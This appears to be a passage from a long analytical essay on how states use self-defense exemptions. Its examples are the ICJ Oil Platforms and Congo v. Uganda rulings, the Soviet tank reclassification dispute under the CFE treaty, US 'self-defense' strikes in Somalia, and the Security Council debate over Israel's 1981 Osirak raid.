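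The Americans' own conduct counted against them. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on neutral ships, but the court found no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. American forces also attacked R-4 because it happened to be there, without having identified it beforehand as something they needed to destroy. Such evidence is useful for testing any claim of defense because it predates the dispute and does not depend on what officials later say they intended.

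The court thought the October 1987 attack might have been proportionate if the other conditions for self-defense had been met, but it found the April 1988 attacks disproportionate. The judges considered Operation Praying Mantis as a whole, which prevented the United States from defending each strike separately as a modest response. They concluded that damage to one warship, with no deaths, did not justify an operation of that size.

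### A finding with no remedy

The court found, by fourteen votes to two, that the treaty's security exemption did not justify the attacks. In the same vote, it rejected Iran's claim for compensation because the treaty protected only commerce between the two countries' territories. Reshadat was under repair when the Americans attacked it, and an American embargo had stopped direct imports of Iranian oil by the time they attacked Salman and Nasr. The court also rejected an American counterclaim over Iranian attacks on shipping, because none of the ships had been trading between the two countries. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003) reports that Judge François Rigaux found it contradictory to hold the attacks unlawful and award nothing for the damage.

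The court rejected the American claim of self-defense sixteen years after the first attack, and the United States paid nothing. The war in the Gulf had ended in 1988, so the finding came too late to restrain the attacks.

### Judges who thought the test too strict

Several judges objected to how the majority had handled the evidence. Higgins (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*, agreed that Iran's treaty claim failed and thought the court should have stopped there. Instead, the court went on to self-defense and called the evidence insufficient without stating how strong the proof had to be. Higgins also found the treatment uneven because the court spent fifteen paragraphs on the conflicting evidence about the missile but only one on the detailed evidence about mines, which all pointed toward Iran and was "on any test rather weighty".

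The treaty exempted measures necessary to protect security interests. Buergenthal argues in *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal* that the court should instead have asked whether the United States had convincing reasons, given the facts it had at the time, to think its measures were necessary. The majority had also considered each piece of evidence separately. Taken together, the evidence might have made it reasonable to believe that Iran fired the missile, especially as Iran denied responsibility for all attacks on neutral ships despite overwhelming evidence that it had carried out some of them.

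The choice between these tests affects anyone who drafts a defensive exemption. Under the majority's test, the state that was hit bears the whole risk that evidence is destroyed in a sinking or explosion. Buergenthal's test protects a government that makes a reasonable mistake, but it depends on what officials knew when they acted. In the Gulf of Tonkin case, the records that could show this stayed secret for forty years.

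Judge Hisashi Owada accepted that the United States bore the burden of proof but was troubled that the two sides had produced evidence unequally. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, he wanted the court to examine the facts much more deeply, on its own initiative if necessary. Neither government had called witnesses at the hearings, so the judges worked from written statements, pictures and competing expert reports.

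Simma (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, agreed that the American attacks were unlawful but objected to the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. He argued that a state that suffers a lesser attack may respond at once with proportionate military measures. This would address criticism of the *Nicaragua* threshold, but it would also give governments a second, looser category of defensive force to invoke.

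Nabil Elaraby, one of the two judges who voted against the first finding, thought the court should have called the American attacks armed reprisals and declared them illegal on that ground.

Higgins's criticism is persuasive on the mine evidence. A navy is unlikely to recover much more than matching serial numbers and a captured minelayer, and the court should have explained what was missing. But the American claim would probably have failed even under a lower standard of proof, because the case for targeting the platforms was so weak.

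### From border defense to occupation

In December 2005 the court ruled on Uganda's claim that its military operations in Congo from September 1998 were self-defense. Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent, to fight rebels who were raiding Uganda across the border. Congo withdrew its consent by August 1998, but the troops stayed and advanced, capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border and occupying the district of Ituri. The judges noted that Uganda had never reported the operations to the Security Council as self-defense, and they found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was behind the raids. They also noted that the aims stated in a Ugandan high command document were mostly preventive, such as denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory. They held that taking distant airports was neither necessary nor proportionate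 to a series of border raids. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

The ruling did not settle the question Higgins had raised about the standard of proof. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, an article comparing the three cases, finds that an implicit standard emerged from *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* but that *Congo v. Uganda* made it unclear again.

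### More than 400 letters and three judgments

Few self-defense claims reach a court judgment. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard Law School study, catalogs Article 51 letters sent to the Security Council from October 1945 to the end of 2018. It contains more than 400 apparent examples, according to Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self-defense and state silence*. Over the same period, the International Court of Justice decided the merits of a self-defense claim in only three disputes between states, the three described here. These numbers do not give an exact rate, because one conflict can produce several letters and some states never write. But a government that sends such a letter can expect that no judge will ever examine its claim.

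Other governments could help check these claims by objecting, but they often say nothing in public. Some lawyers treat that silence as a sign that a claim is acceptable. The study's *Part IV Conclusion* observes that scholars who give silence legal weight usually do so in support of broad claims to use force. It advises caution because not all states seem to learn of the letters when the Council receives them, and a government can hardly have agreed to a claim it has not seen. Modirzadeh later raised the problem at the United Nations in a briefing that covered counterterrorism operations on another state's territory without that state's consent.

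The Council's response can also be incomplete. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, it demanded by thirteen votes to none that Iran stop attacking seven Arab states. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto and warns against reading it as a finding that the strikes were lawful.

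## Soviet tanks reassigned to coastal defense, 1990–91

In 1990, as it was agreeing to limits on its weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union moved three army divisions to its coastal defense forces and then argued that their tanks did not count toward the limits. This is the closest precedent for how someone might try to get around an engagement cap, since the limit was a number and the Soviet government tried to stay under it by reclassifying tanks. In the Gulf of Tonkin and the Persian Gulf, the American government had to point to an attack before it could claim self-defense, but a government can reclassify weapons without pointing to an attack.

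### The ceilings and the counting rule

On November 19, 1990, sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the collapsing Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris. They limited the weapons needed for a surprise attack or a large offensive so that neither side could launch one. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Soviet share included 13,150 tanks, 20,000 armored vehicles and 13,175 artillery pieces. States had 40 months after the treaty took effect to reach these levels. The chief American negotiator, R. James Woolsey, called the result *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences* in a speech to the other delegations.

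The counting rule in Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* makes all weapons of the five types in the area "subject to the numerical limitations", with seven exceptions. Six cover weapons that are being manufactured, used only for research, held in historical collections, awaiting disposal, awaiting export, or passing through the area for no more than seven days. The other covers armored vehicles and some helicopters that belong to internal security forces, but not those forces' tanks or artillery. There is no exception for naval equipment or for weapons with a defensive purpose.

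A state's use of the exceptions also had to match its normal practices. *Article III*, an American government analysis of the rule, says that a country that had kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly declare 500. It puts the burden of proof on the state that claims an exception.

### What the data books showed

On November 18, the day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged books listing their countries' forces. The Soviet figures looked far too low. *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, a history of the treaty's first two years, reports that American officials put the shortfall at 20,000 to 40,000 items. The Soviet Union had moved most of the missing equipment east of the Urals.

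Within weeks the delegates had found another problem in the same books. The Soviet high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions, which are infantry divisions with armored vehicles and tanks of their own, and had left their equipment out of the total. It had also left out the weapons of several other organizations, more than 6,000 items in all. In corrected data of February 14, 1991, the Soviet Union gave up part of this claim. It accepted, for example, that tanks held by internal security organizations counted. It still excluded almost 5,500 items, nearly all of them in three forces:

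| Force | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defense | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The history places the three divisions in the naval infantry, but an American government paper on the dispute, printed with Woolsey's speech, describes them as new coastal defense divisions. The numbers fit the paper better, because the naval infantry's 120 tanks would be far too few for three divisions.

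The Soviet records were a better source for this discovery than satellites could have been, because a satellite photograph of a tank doesn't show whether the army or the navy commands it. American intelligence had trouble even counting the weapons, because it had lost track of those moving east. Its estimates did not come within 2,000 to 3,000 items of the Soviet figures until about three months after the signing.

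### The argument about naval forces

The mandate for the negotiations, which the two alliances had agreed to in January 1989, excluded naval forces. Coastal defense and naval infantry belonged to the navy, so the Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover their tanks.

The American paper answers that the treaty governs regardless of the mandate, and that Article III has no naval exception. Soviet negotiators had never asked for one. The mandate covered equipment permanently based on land, and its reference to naval forces meant forces that operate mainly at sea. Transferring a coastal tank from the army to the navy also left it just as useful in a land war.

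The treatment of aircraft supports the American reading. The signatories exempted land-based naval aircraft from the treaty's ceilings, but they did so in a separate declaration that limited each alliance to 430, of which one country could hold up to 400. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a Senate report on the treaty, the limit was meant to stop the Soviet Union from moving aircraft from its air force to its navy. Negotiators who had seen this danger with aircraft and set a limit to prevent it are unlikely to have left an unlimited, unwritten exception for tanks, though Moscow could have cited the declaration as evidence that naval equipment was a separate matter.

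The reassigned tanks would have put the Soviet Union only about 7 percent over its tank limit, but the same argument would have covered any number of tanks, and the high command could have reassigned more divisions later. In written answers published among the *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*, Secretary of State James Baker said the limits would be "virtually meaningless" if a state could exempt equipment by moving it to an organization that it did not consider part of its conventional forces.

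The Soviet legal argument rested on who commanded the tanks, not on the word "defense" in the new divisions' name, and it would have worked equally well for a naval force trained to invade. The case is therefore a precedent for reclassification in general, but it does not show how governments would argue over a clause that exempts defensive action.

### Delay and settlement

All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet position, including the Soviet Union's former allies. President George H. W. Bush would not send the Conventional Forces in Europe treaty to the Senate. Ronald Lehman, director of the American arms control agency, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on March 20, 1991 that follow-on talks about troop numbers would make no progress until Moscow resolved the problem. Secretary of State James Baker had also tied the dispute to START, the treaty being negotiated on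 long-range nuclear weapons. At the same hearing, Senator Joseph Biden said the Soviet claim resembled the Reagan administration's attempt to justify a broad reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

Some people suspected that the Soviet military wanted the treaty to fail. Baker saw signs of disagreement between Soviet officers and civilians but called any account of their internal decisions "pure speculation". The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* describes the General Staff as strongly opposed to counting the weapons. The General Staff's chief, General Mikhail Moiseyev, came to Washington in May 1991 with an order from President Mikhail Gorbachev "not to come home without this problem being resolved". Baker and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on the outline of a settlement in Lisbon on June 1, and on June 14 the Soviet Union made a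 legally binding statement to the other signatories in Vienna.

The Soviet Union kept its coastal defense and naval infantry units but agreed to limit its other forces so that the total stayed within the treaty's ceilings. If those units held 933 tanks, for example, all its other forces in the area could hold only 12,217, for a total of 13,150. It had to make additional cuts equal to what the two forces held when it signed the treaty: 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It could meet part of this obligation by withdrawing weapons beyond the Urals and destroying an equal number there, in a way that satellites could see. Half of the 933 tanks had to be eliminated within the treaty area. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, another American government document, American lawyers pointed out that this made 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators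 called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

The settlement let the Soviet Union reclassify 753 of the armored vehicles by a method the treaty already permitted. Workers had to remove the seats on one side of each vehicle and weld in ammunition racks. The vehicle could then carry fewer troops, and the treaty no longer counted it as a personnel carrier. This reclassification depended on a physical change that inspectors could see, whereas the transfer to coastal defense had changed only the chain of command.

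The Soviet Union did gain an exemption from the ceilings for the 1,701 personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. The carriers guarded missile sites, so they fitted the exception for internal security. In return, the Soviet Union agreed not to add to them or give those forces any other type of weapon that the treaty limited. Coastal defense units were also exempt from routine inspection. Other states could ask to inspect them, and the Soviet Union could refuse, but its negotiators conceded that systematic refusal would break the undertaking.

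The most important sentence in the statement dealt with future disputes. Under it, all land-based weapons of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty, the statement or the declaration on naval aircraft provided otherwise. Neither side had to concede its reading of Article III, since the other signatories maintained that the treaty had covered the weapons all along and the Soviet government could maintain that only its new statement did. The drafters described the disputed weapons as "in the Treaty-limited categories" rather than "limited by the Treaty". Leaving the disagreement unresolved was sensible because the tanks now counted under either reading.

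Bush sent the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to the Senate in July 1991, and the United States ratified it that December, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Wilcox (2020), in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, dates Russia's abandonment of the treaty to 2015.

### The weapons that went east

The Soviet Union moved much more equipment beyond the Urals than it reassigned to coastal defense. By its own account, it took about 57,300 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces out of the treaty area between January 1989 and the signing; senators spoke of 75,000. The treaty text allowed this because its limits did not apply east of the Urals, and no signatory had yet accepted them when the equipment left. Soviet officials said that Gorbachev had announced some of the withdrawals in 1988, that units leaving Eastern Europe had nowhere to store their equipment,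 and that the treaty area had too few facilities to destroy it in time.

The Soviets were also avoiding the destruction of most of the equipment. American officials had expected the treaty to eliminate some 100,000 pieces of Soviet equipment, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) puts the final figure at about 23,000. On June 14 the Soviet Union made a political pledge, not legally binding, to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons in the east and not to form the rest into a strategic reserve.

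Moving tanks beyond the Urals weakened the treaty but still served part of its purpose, because an army based there would have had to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, and other governments would probably have noticed. The coastal defense divisions, however, were still in Europe with all their tanks.

### Offensive and defensive weapons

The earlier World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, had tried to limit weapons according to their purpose. Britain and other governments proposed to abolish or restrict the most "offensive" weapons and let states keep those they needed for defense. In April the delegates accepted the principle and asked committees of experts to identify the offensive weapons, but the experts could not agree. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to own tanks, called all tanks offensive, while countries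 that had tanks would give up only the heaviest. Britain and the United States, which had large battleships, regarded submarines as offensive, but weaker navies considered them a defense against battleships. Germany left in October 1933, and the conference broke up in 1934 without a treaty.

The CFE negotiators faced a similar problem when the Warsaw Pact, which had many aircraft meant for defense, asked to leave them out. The two sides discussed a separate allowance for interceptors, the fighters that shoot down other aircraft. In October 1990 Moscow dropped the idea, and NATO accepted a higher ceiling for all combat aircraft. For helicopters, the negotiators used a test that inspectors could apply. Helicopters counted if they fired guided weapons through an integrated aiming system, but not if they had only simpler weapons for self-defense. In both cases the negotiators avoided having to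 judge what a pilot intended to do.

### Why shots are harder to count than tanks

An engagement cap could follow the rule that settled the Soviet dispute and count every attack, whatever its label. That rule made the Soviet Union give up other tanks, but it would make a ship under missile attack run out of permitted interceptions, so the cap would need some other safeguard.

Tanks can also be inspected long after a dispute begins, while a shot is over in seconds. The argument over the coastal defense divisions lasted seven months, and the weapons could still be counted and destroyed when it ended. Whether a shot was defensive depends on what it was aimed at and what that target was doing, and usually only the side that fired has records of that.

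Even the number of tanks was less certain than the settlement suggests. Senator Richard Lugar, who supported the treaty, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that the United States could not detect most small-scale cheating. He thought the Soviet Union might have left thousands of undeclared items in the treaty area and that the true number might never be known. He accepted this because a few hidden tanks could not threaten Western Europe, and a force large enough to do so would take time to assemble and be hard to hide. But a few attacks by autonomous weapons, mislabeled as self-defense, could do serious harm before anyone noticed the mislabeling.

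The other signatories also had unusual leverage in 1991 because they were at peace with the Soviet Union and could refuse to ratify a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. A government that suspected an enemy of mislabeling attacks during a war would have much less leverage.

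## Self-defense strikes in Somalia under White House limits

In May 2013 President Barack Obama restricted American attacks on suspected terrorists outside war zones. Unlike the Soviet Union's tank limits, the restriction required no negotiation with other governments, and as commander in chief Obama could order the military to obey it. But it did not apply to self-defense. Within three years American forces in Somalia were regularly using that exemption. In March 2016 they bombed a training camp, citing self-defense, and reportedly killed 150 fighters.

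The fighters belonged to al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group affiliated with al-Qaeda. American special operations troops were in Somalia to advise the Somali soldiers and African Union peacekeepers who were fighting the group.

### What the 2013 guidance required

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), usually called the Presidential Policy Guidance, set out Obama's rules for "direct action", which meant capturing or attacking terrorist suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities" such as Afghanistan. An agency that wanted to carry out strikes in a country first had to write an operational plan. Its lawyers reviewed the plan, then officials from the other national security departments did, and then the president approved or rejected it. Adding a named person to the target list required a further review.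 If the department heads disagreed, or the person was an American, the president had to decide.

Even with these approvals, the agency could strike only if it was nearly certain that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be hurt. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that there was no other reasonable alternative. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". A threat to foreign nationals was enough only in extraordinary cases that the president approved.

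If a target was about to escape, the guidance let the agency ask the president for permission to depart from its plan. Within 48 hours of any strike, the agency had to explain in writing why the strike had met the criteria and estimate how many fighters it had killed or wounded.

These limits did not apply to self-defense strikes. The government blacked out parts of the guidance before releasing it in 2016, and the readable parts contain no clause on self-defense. But in November 2016 the *New York Times* reported, in an article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, that the military had "routinely invoked a built-in exception" for self-defense over the previous year. The exception could cover strikes to help foreign partners when no Americans were at direct risk. When President Donald Trump replaced the guidance, the White House (2017) put the exception in a footnote, which excluded lethal force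 in defense of a unit or of foreign partner forces from the definition of direct action. The exception is consistent with the military's standing rules, under which political limits on a mission do not restrict a commander's duty to defend the unit.

### How the military defines a threat

*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for Army lawyers, explains the military's standing rules, which date from 2005 and allow American forces to act in self-defense against a *hostile act* or *hostile intent*. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Both terms also cover force or threats of force that obstruct the mission of American forces.

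Under the rules, troops at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". That sentence first appeared in the 2005 edition, according to research by the military lawyer Eric Montalvo described in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston 2019). Montalvo connected it with the 2002 National Security Strategy, in which the Bush administration argued for acting against threats earlier than the law had traditionally allowed. European forces use the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

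Gaston, who drew on more than 75 interviews with military lawyers, commanders and others, found that American forces often took "imminent" to mean the last good chance to stop an attack, even if the attack itself was days or weeks away. One lawyer reasoned that a man digging a hole in a road counted as hostile because troops might have no later chance to stop him from planting a bomb. A German commander recalled that when aerial surveillance found a bomb maker several days' drive from any international troops, the commander's American colleagues considered it a clear case of hostile intent.

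The definition also gave troops an easy way to justify attacks. In February 2010, a member of an American drone crew watching a convoy in Afghanistan cited hostile intent and said, "I'm pretty sure we are covered." The vehicles turned out to contain only civilians.

The rules allow a response more powerful than the threat, as long as it does not exceed what the forces need to "respond decisively". Aircraft may also respond on behalf of troops on the ground, so a rifle pointed at one soldier could justify an airstrike.

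Collective self-defense extends this protection to foreign forces, but only those the United States has designated, and only the president or the defense secretary may authorize it. American units always keep the right to defend themselves, so a White House that wanted fewer exempt strikes could withhold or narrow the protection of partners without leaving its own troops defenseless.

### The Raso camp, March 2016

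On March 5, 2016, drones and manned aircraft bombed Raso, an al-Shabaab training camp about 120 miles north of Mogadishu. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon statement on airstrike in Somalia* (2016) describes the attack as self-defense and defense of the African Union force. Fighters were due to leave the camp, and the Pentagon considered them an imminent threat to American and African Union troops in Somalia.

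The Pentagon had watched the camp for several weeks and thought the fighters were preparing a large attack, "likely" on African or American personnel, according to the Associated Press report *Pentagon* (Baldor, 2016). The Pentagon's spokesman gave no specifics about the planned attack, Stars and Stripes reported. The announcement did not give the distance to the nearest American troops or name the official who had approved the strike.

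The military initially estimated that the strike killed 150 people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Unprecedented death toll from US air strike in Somalia* (2016) compares this with the highest toll the Bureau had previously recorded for a drone strike, 81 people killed in Pakistan in 2006. The monitoring group Airwars lists 150 to 200 fighters reported killed and no reports of civilian harm.

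Robert Taylor, the Pentagon's acting general counsel, said the strike was the "last, best opportunity" to stop an imminent threat. He denied that this reasoning would let the United States attack any al-Shabaab fighter at any time. The closing window was a fair reason to bomb the fighters before they scattered, but a poor reason for not asking the White House first. Self-defense is exempt because troops under attack have no time to ask permission, and officials who had watched a camp for weeks probably did have time. They may have learned only at the end that the fighters were leaving, but the 2013 guidance had a procedure for fleeting targets that went through the president.

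The self-defense label also loosened a second limit. In 2001 Congress had authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. In Somalia, the Pentagon applied that law only to individuals it had identified as part of al-Qaeda, not to al-Shabaab as a whole. When the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage asked whether this had changed, the Department of Defense (2016) answered that it had not. It said that strikes "in the tactical defense of U.S. and partner nation ground force units" did not require analyzing whether each target was part of al-Qaeda. It gave the same explanation for strikes in June, July and November 2015.

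Gaston (2016), in *Do the Strikes on al Shabaab Stretch the AUMF*, concluded that the Raso strike rested on unit self-defense and not on the 2001 law. The Pentagon's answer only partly supports this, because the Pentagon also described such strikes as "necessary and appropriate force" under that law. But Gaston's larger concern applies under either reading. Congress had authorized American troops to be in Somalia to fight certain members of al-Qaeda, and once there, they could use force against anyone who threatened them or their partners.

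The defense of African Union troops was also new in international law. The law professor Ashley Deeks knew of no earlier case in which a state had used a form of collective self-defense to protect a peacekeeping force.

In November 2016 the Obama administration decided that the 2001 law covered al-Shabaab as a group after all. The following spring, Trump exempted Somalia from the 2013 guidance at the Pentagon's request, as The Intercept (2017) reported. Commanders could now strike people merely for being al-Shabaab fighters, without other departments vetting the target, according to a *New York Times* article that News Sniffer preserved. They no longer needed to claim self-defense to bomb a training camp, and in November 2017 they bombed one, killing more than 100 suspected militants. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported about 30 airstrikes that year, twice as many as in 2016.

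### The strikes of July and August 2021

The exemption became important again under President Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021 and required White House approval for most proposed strikes. Africa Command, the American military headquarters for the continent, asked to carry out several drone strikes on al-Shabaab, and the White House rejected a handful because they did not meet its new standards. The United States carried out no airstrikes in Somalia for six months.

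On July 20 Africa Command struck al-Shabaab fighters near the town of Galkayo without asking the White House. The fighters were threatening Somali commandos from Danab, a brigade that American troops had trained. No Americans were with the commandos, but American forces were advising them remotely, Pentagon spokeswoman Cindi King says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Conducts First Airstrike in Somalia Under Biden Administration*. Before leaving office, Trump had moved most of the 700 American troops in Somalia to Kenya and Djibouti, according to a *New York Times* report on RallyPoint.

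The Pentagon confirmed that General Stephen Townsend, the head of Africa Command, had ordered the strike, according to Raynaldo's *U.S. Army Gen. Townsend Ordered Airstrike Against Al-Shabaab in SOMALIA* (2021). King explained that Africa Command had its own authority to support allied forces in collective self-defense, which covered partners designated by a regional commander such as Townsend. Townsend's post therefore also allowed him to decide whom the exemption protected.

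A second strike followed on July 23, and SOFREP, a military news site, reported a third. On August 24 U.S. Africa Command (2021) announced another strike, this one near Cammaara, in defense of Somali partners fighting al-Shabaab. The command again acted on its authority to defend designated partners, which it now said came from the 2001 law. Most American troops were still based outside Somalia.

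Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, found the July 20 explanation "very puzzling", Common Dreams (2021) reported. Collective self-defense under Article 51 excuses force that would otherwise violate the UN Charter. Somalia's government had cooperated in this strike, so Hathaway did not think it would have violated the Charter in the first place. She asked whether the label was a way around the new restrictions on drone strikes. King later cited Article 51 in defense of the strikes, but the label's clearest practical effect was to let Africa Command act without White House approval.

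The July strike near Galkayo was a stronger case for self-defense than Raso because the fighting had already begun, but a weaker one because no Americans were there. At Raso, the Pentagon said Americans were among those at risk from an attack that had not yet started. Both strikes relied on broad claims, at Raso about when a threat is imminent and near Galkayo about whom American forces may defend.

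Counts of self-defense strikes are incomplete. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded ten American attacks in Somalia in 2015, and the Pentagon described strikes in three months of that year as tactical defense. Africa Command announced at least three self-defense strikes in September 2016. The United States carried out at least four strikes in the five weeks from July 20, 2021, which the Pentagon defended as collective self-defense. The Long War Journal's *AFRICOM launches ‘self-defense’ airstrikes against Shabaab in Somalia* (2023) counts four self-defense strikes in the first three weeks of July 2023, out of 13 airstrikes of all kinds that year. These figures can't establish a trend, but they show that the label was in regular use under both Obama and Biden.

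### Whether partnerships create the occasion

Critics of the exemption point to what happens before the shooting starts. The American government sends advisers to work with a foreign unit, the unit goes looking for al-Shabaab, and al-Shabaab attacks it. American aircraft may then strike without approval from Washington, and everyone involved may be honest in calling the strike self-defense.

*In Somalia, U.S. Escalates a Shadow War*, a *New York Times* investigation from October 2016, quotes the Somalia expert Ken Menkhaus as saying that more American support on the ground made it more likely that advisers would "periodically be in positions where Al Shabab is about to launch an attack". The Long War Journal's *US launches ‘self-defense strike’ against Shabaab in southern Somalia* (2016) accuses the Obama administration of trying to hide combat behind a mission to advise and assist.

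Katherine Yon Ebright (2022), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, extended the criticism far beyond Somalia in the report *Secret War*. Ebright argued that the Pentagon's use of three loosely supervised programs for working with foreign forces had led to fighting. In a summary for Just Security, Ebright wrote that these partnerships had drawn the United States into conflicts "never approved by Congress". Some of these conflicts were with groups that the government had never publicly said the 2001 law covered, such as Boko Haram in Cameroon. The Intercept (2022) reported that Ebright counted more than a dozen such "secret wars" over two decades.

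The military replies that its partners were under real attack. According to U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Self-Defense Strikes in Somalia* (2016), a large group of al-Shabaab fighters attacked a Somali-led operation near Tortoroow on September 5, 2016, and two American strikes then killed four of them. Fighting near Galkayo was still going on when U.S. Africa Command (2021) announced its strike on July 20, 2021, which makes an invented attack unlikely. A government that trains soldiers and helps plan their missions also has good reason to defend them when they come under fire.

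This reply is persuasive about the moment of the strike, but Ebright and Menkhaus are mainly concerned with the earlier decision to work alongside a force that would be attacked. That decision makes exempt strikes more likely, and reviewing strikes one by one would miss it. Gaston cites the military lawyer Gary Corn on a more deliberate version, "baited self-defense", in which troops draw insurgents out in order to be allowed to fire on them. Critics of the Somalia strikes describe something less calculated, but it has a similar effect on the number of attacks.

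Defending partners also makes a claim of self-defense harder to check, because the Americans may depend on others to tell them who is attacking whom. In September 2016 an American airstrike killed more than a dozen Somali government soldiers. Somali officials said clan rivals had tricked the Americans with false intelligence. Advisers working remotely have even less chance to see such a mistake themselves.

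Congress has had trouble checking these claims too. After an ambush in Niger killed four American soldiers in 2017, Congress demanded more reports on how the government was using force. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative*, the White House and the Pentagon delayed or failed to submit several of them, including some on collective self-defense.

### The rules since 2022

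Biden approved permanent rules in 2022. The White House told Congress in its *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) that they set "rigorous standards and procedures" for direct action outside areas of active hostilities. But the memorandum, which the White House partly declassified in 2023, preserves the exemption that lets agencies use their existing authority to defend their personnel, other Americans, and "foreign partners or allies" who are under attack or face an imminent one. The administration included partners in the exemption even though it knew of the dispute over the 2021 strikes.

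In February 2025, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, loosened the limits to give commanders more freedom to order strikes outside war zones. It is unclear whether the exemption in Biden's memorandum still applies in 2026, but commanders need it less when they can order ordinary strikes themselves. The American military still uses the self-defense label, as it did in 2026 for strikes on Iran during a ceasefire.

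## Anticipatory self-defense from Osirak in 1981 to Iran in 2026

In Somalia, al-Shabaab was already at war with the forces that American troops were advising, so the argument over the Raso strike was about how soon the next attack would come. Governments have also claimed self-defense against states that had no known attack under way. Israel claimed it in 1981 after bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the bombing. In 2026 the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, partly over Iran's nuclear program, and the Council did not criticize either attacker. The legal arguments changed much less between 1981 and 2026 than the Council's response did.

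### The Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons and required it to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel, which had not joined the treaty, told the Security Council that Iraq was secretly working toward a bomb and that the raid was self-defense.

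The UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) is the record of the final debate. In that debate, Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that Iraq could have obtained material for a bomb in two ways. It could have removed the reactor's highly enriched uranium fuel, but inspectors had checked the fuel in January and found nothing missing. Or it could have surrounded the reactor core with natural uranium to make plutonium, perhaps enough for one bomb a year, but Eklund said an ordinary visual inspection would have revealed that.

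Yehuda Blum, the Israeli ambassador, replied that inspectors came only three or four times a year, gave advance notice, and could examine only what Iraq had declared. He asked why a country with so much oil needed the reactor, and why it had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when it could have had a safer kind. These were good reasons for suspicion, but they concerned Iraq's ability to build a bomb. As evidence of hostile intent, Blum cited Iraq's record of war with Israel, not preparations for a particular attack.

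Blum made two legal arguments. The first was that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel for over thirty years and had never signed even an armistice. *A legal defense of the Israeli raid*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, argued similarly that Iraq had chosen a state of war and that Israel could therefore lawfully destroy the reactor. Blum's second argument was that nuclear weapons had made the *Caroline* test absurd. He quoted the American law professor Myres McDougal, who had written in 1963 that the Charter could not require threatened states to behave like "sitting ducks". He also quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had called it a "travesty" to make a defending state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow.

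Iraq's delegate then read out the whole passage from Waldock, including the conditions that Blum, the Israeli ambassador, had left out. Waldock would allow a state to strike first only if the United Nations had failed to act adequately and an attack had become "manifestly imminent", within "the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*". Blum had told the Council that the *Caroline* test was obsolete while relying on a lawyer whose argument depended on it.

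On June 19 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It also found that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. It imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on America's veto power.

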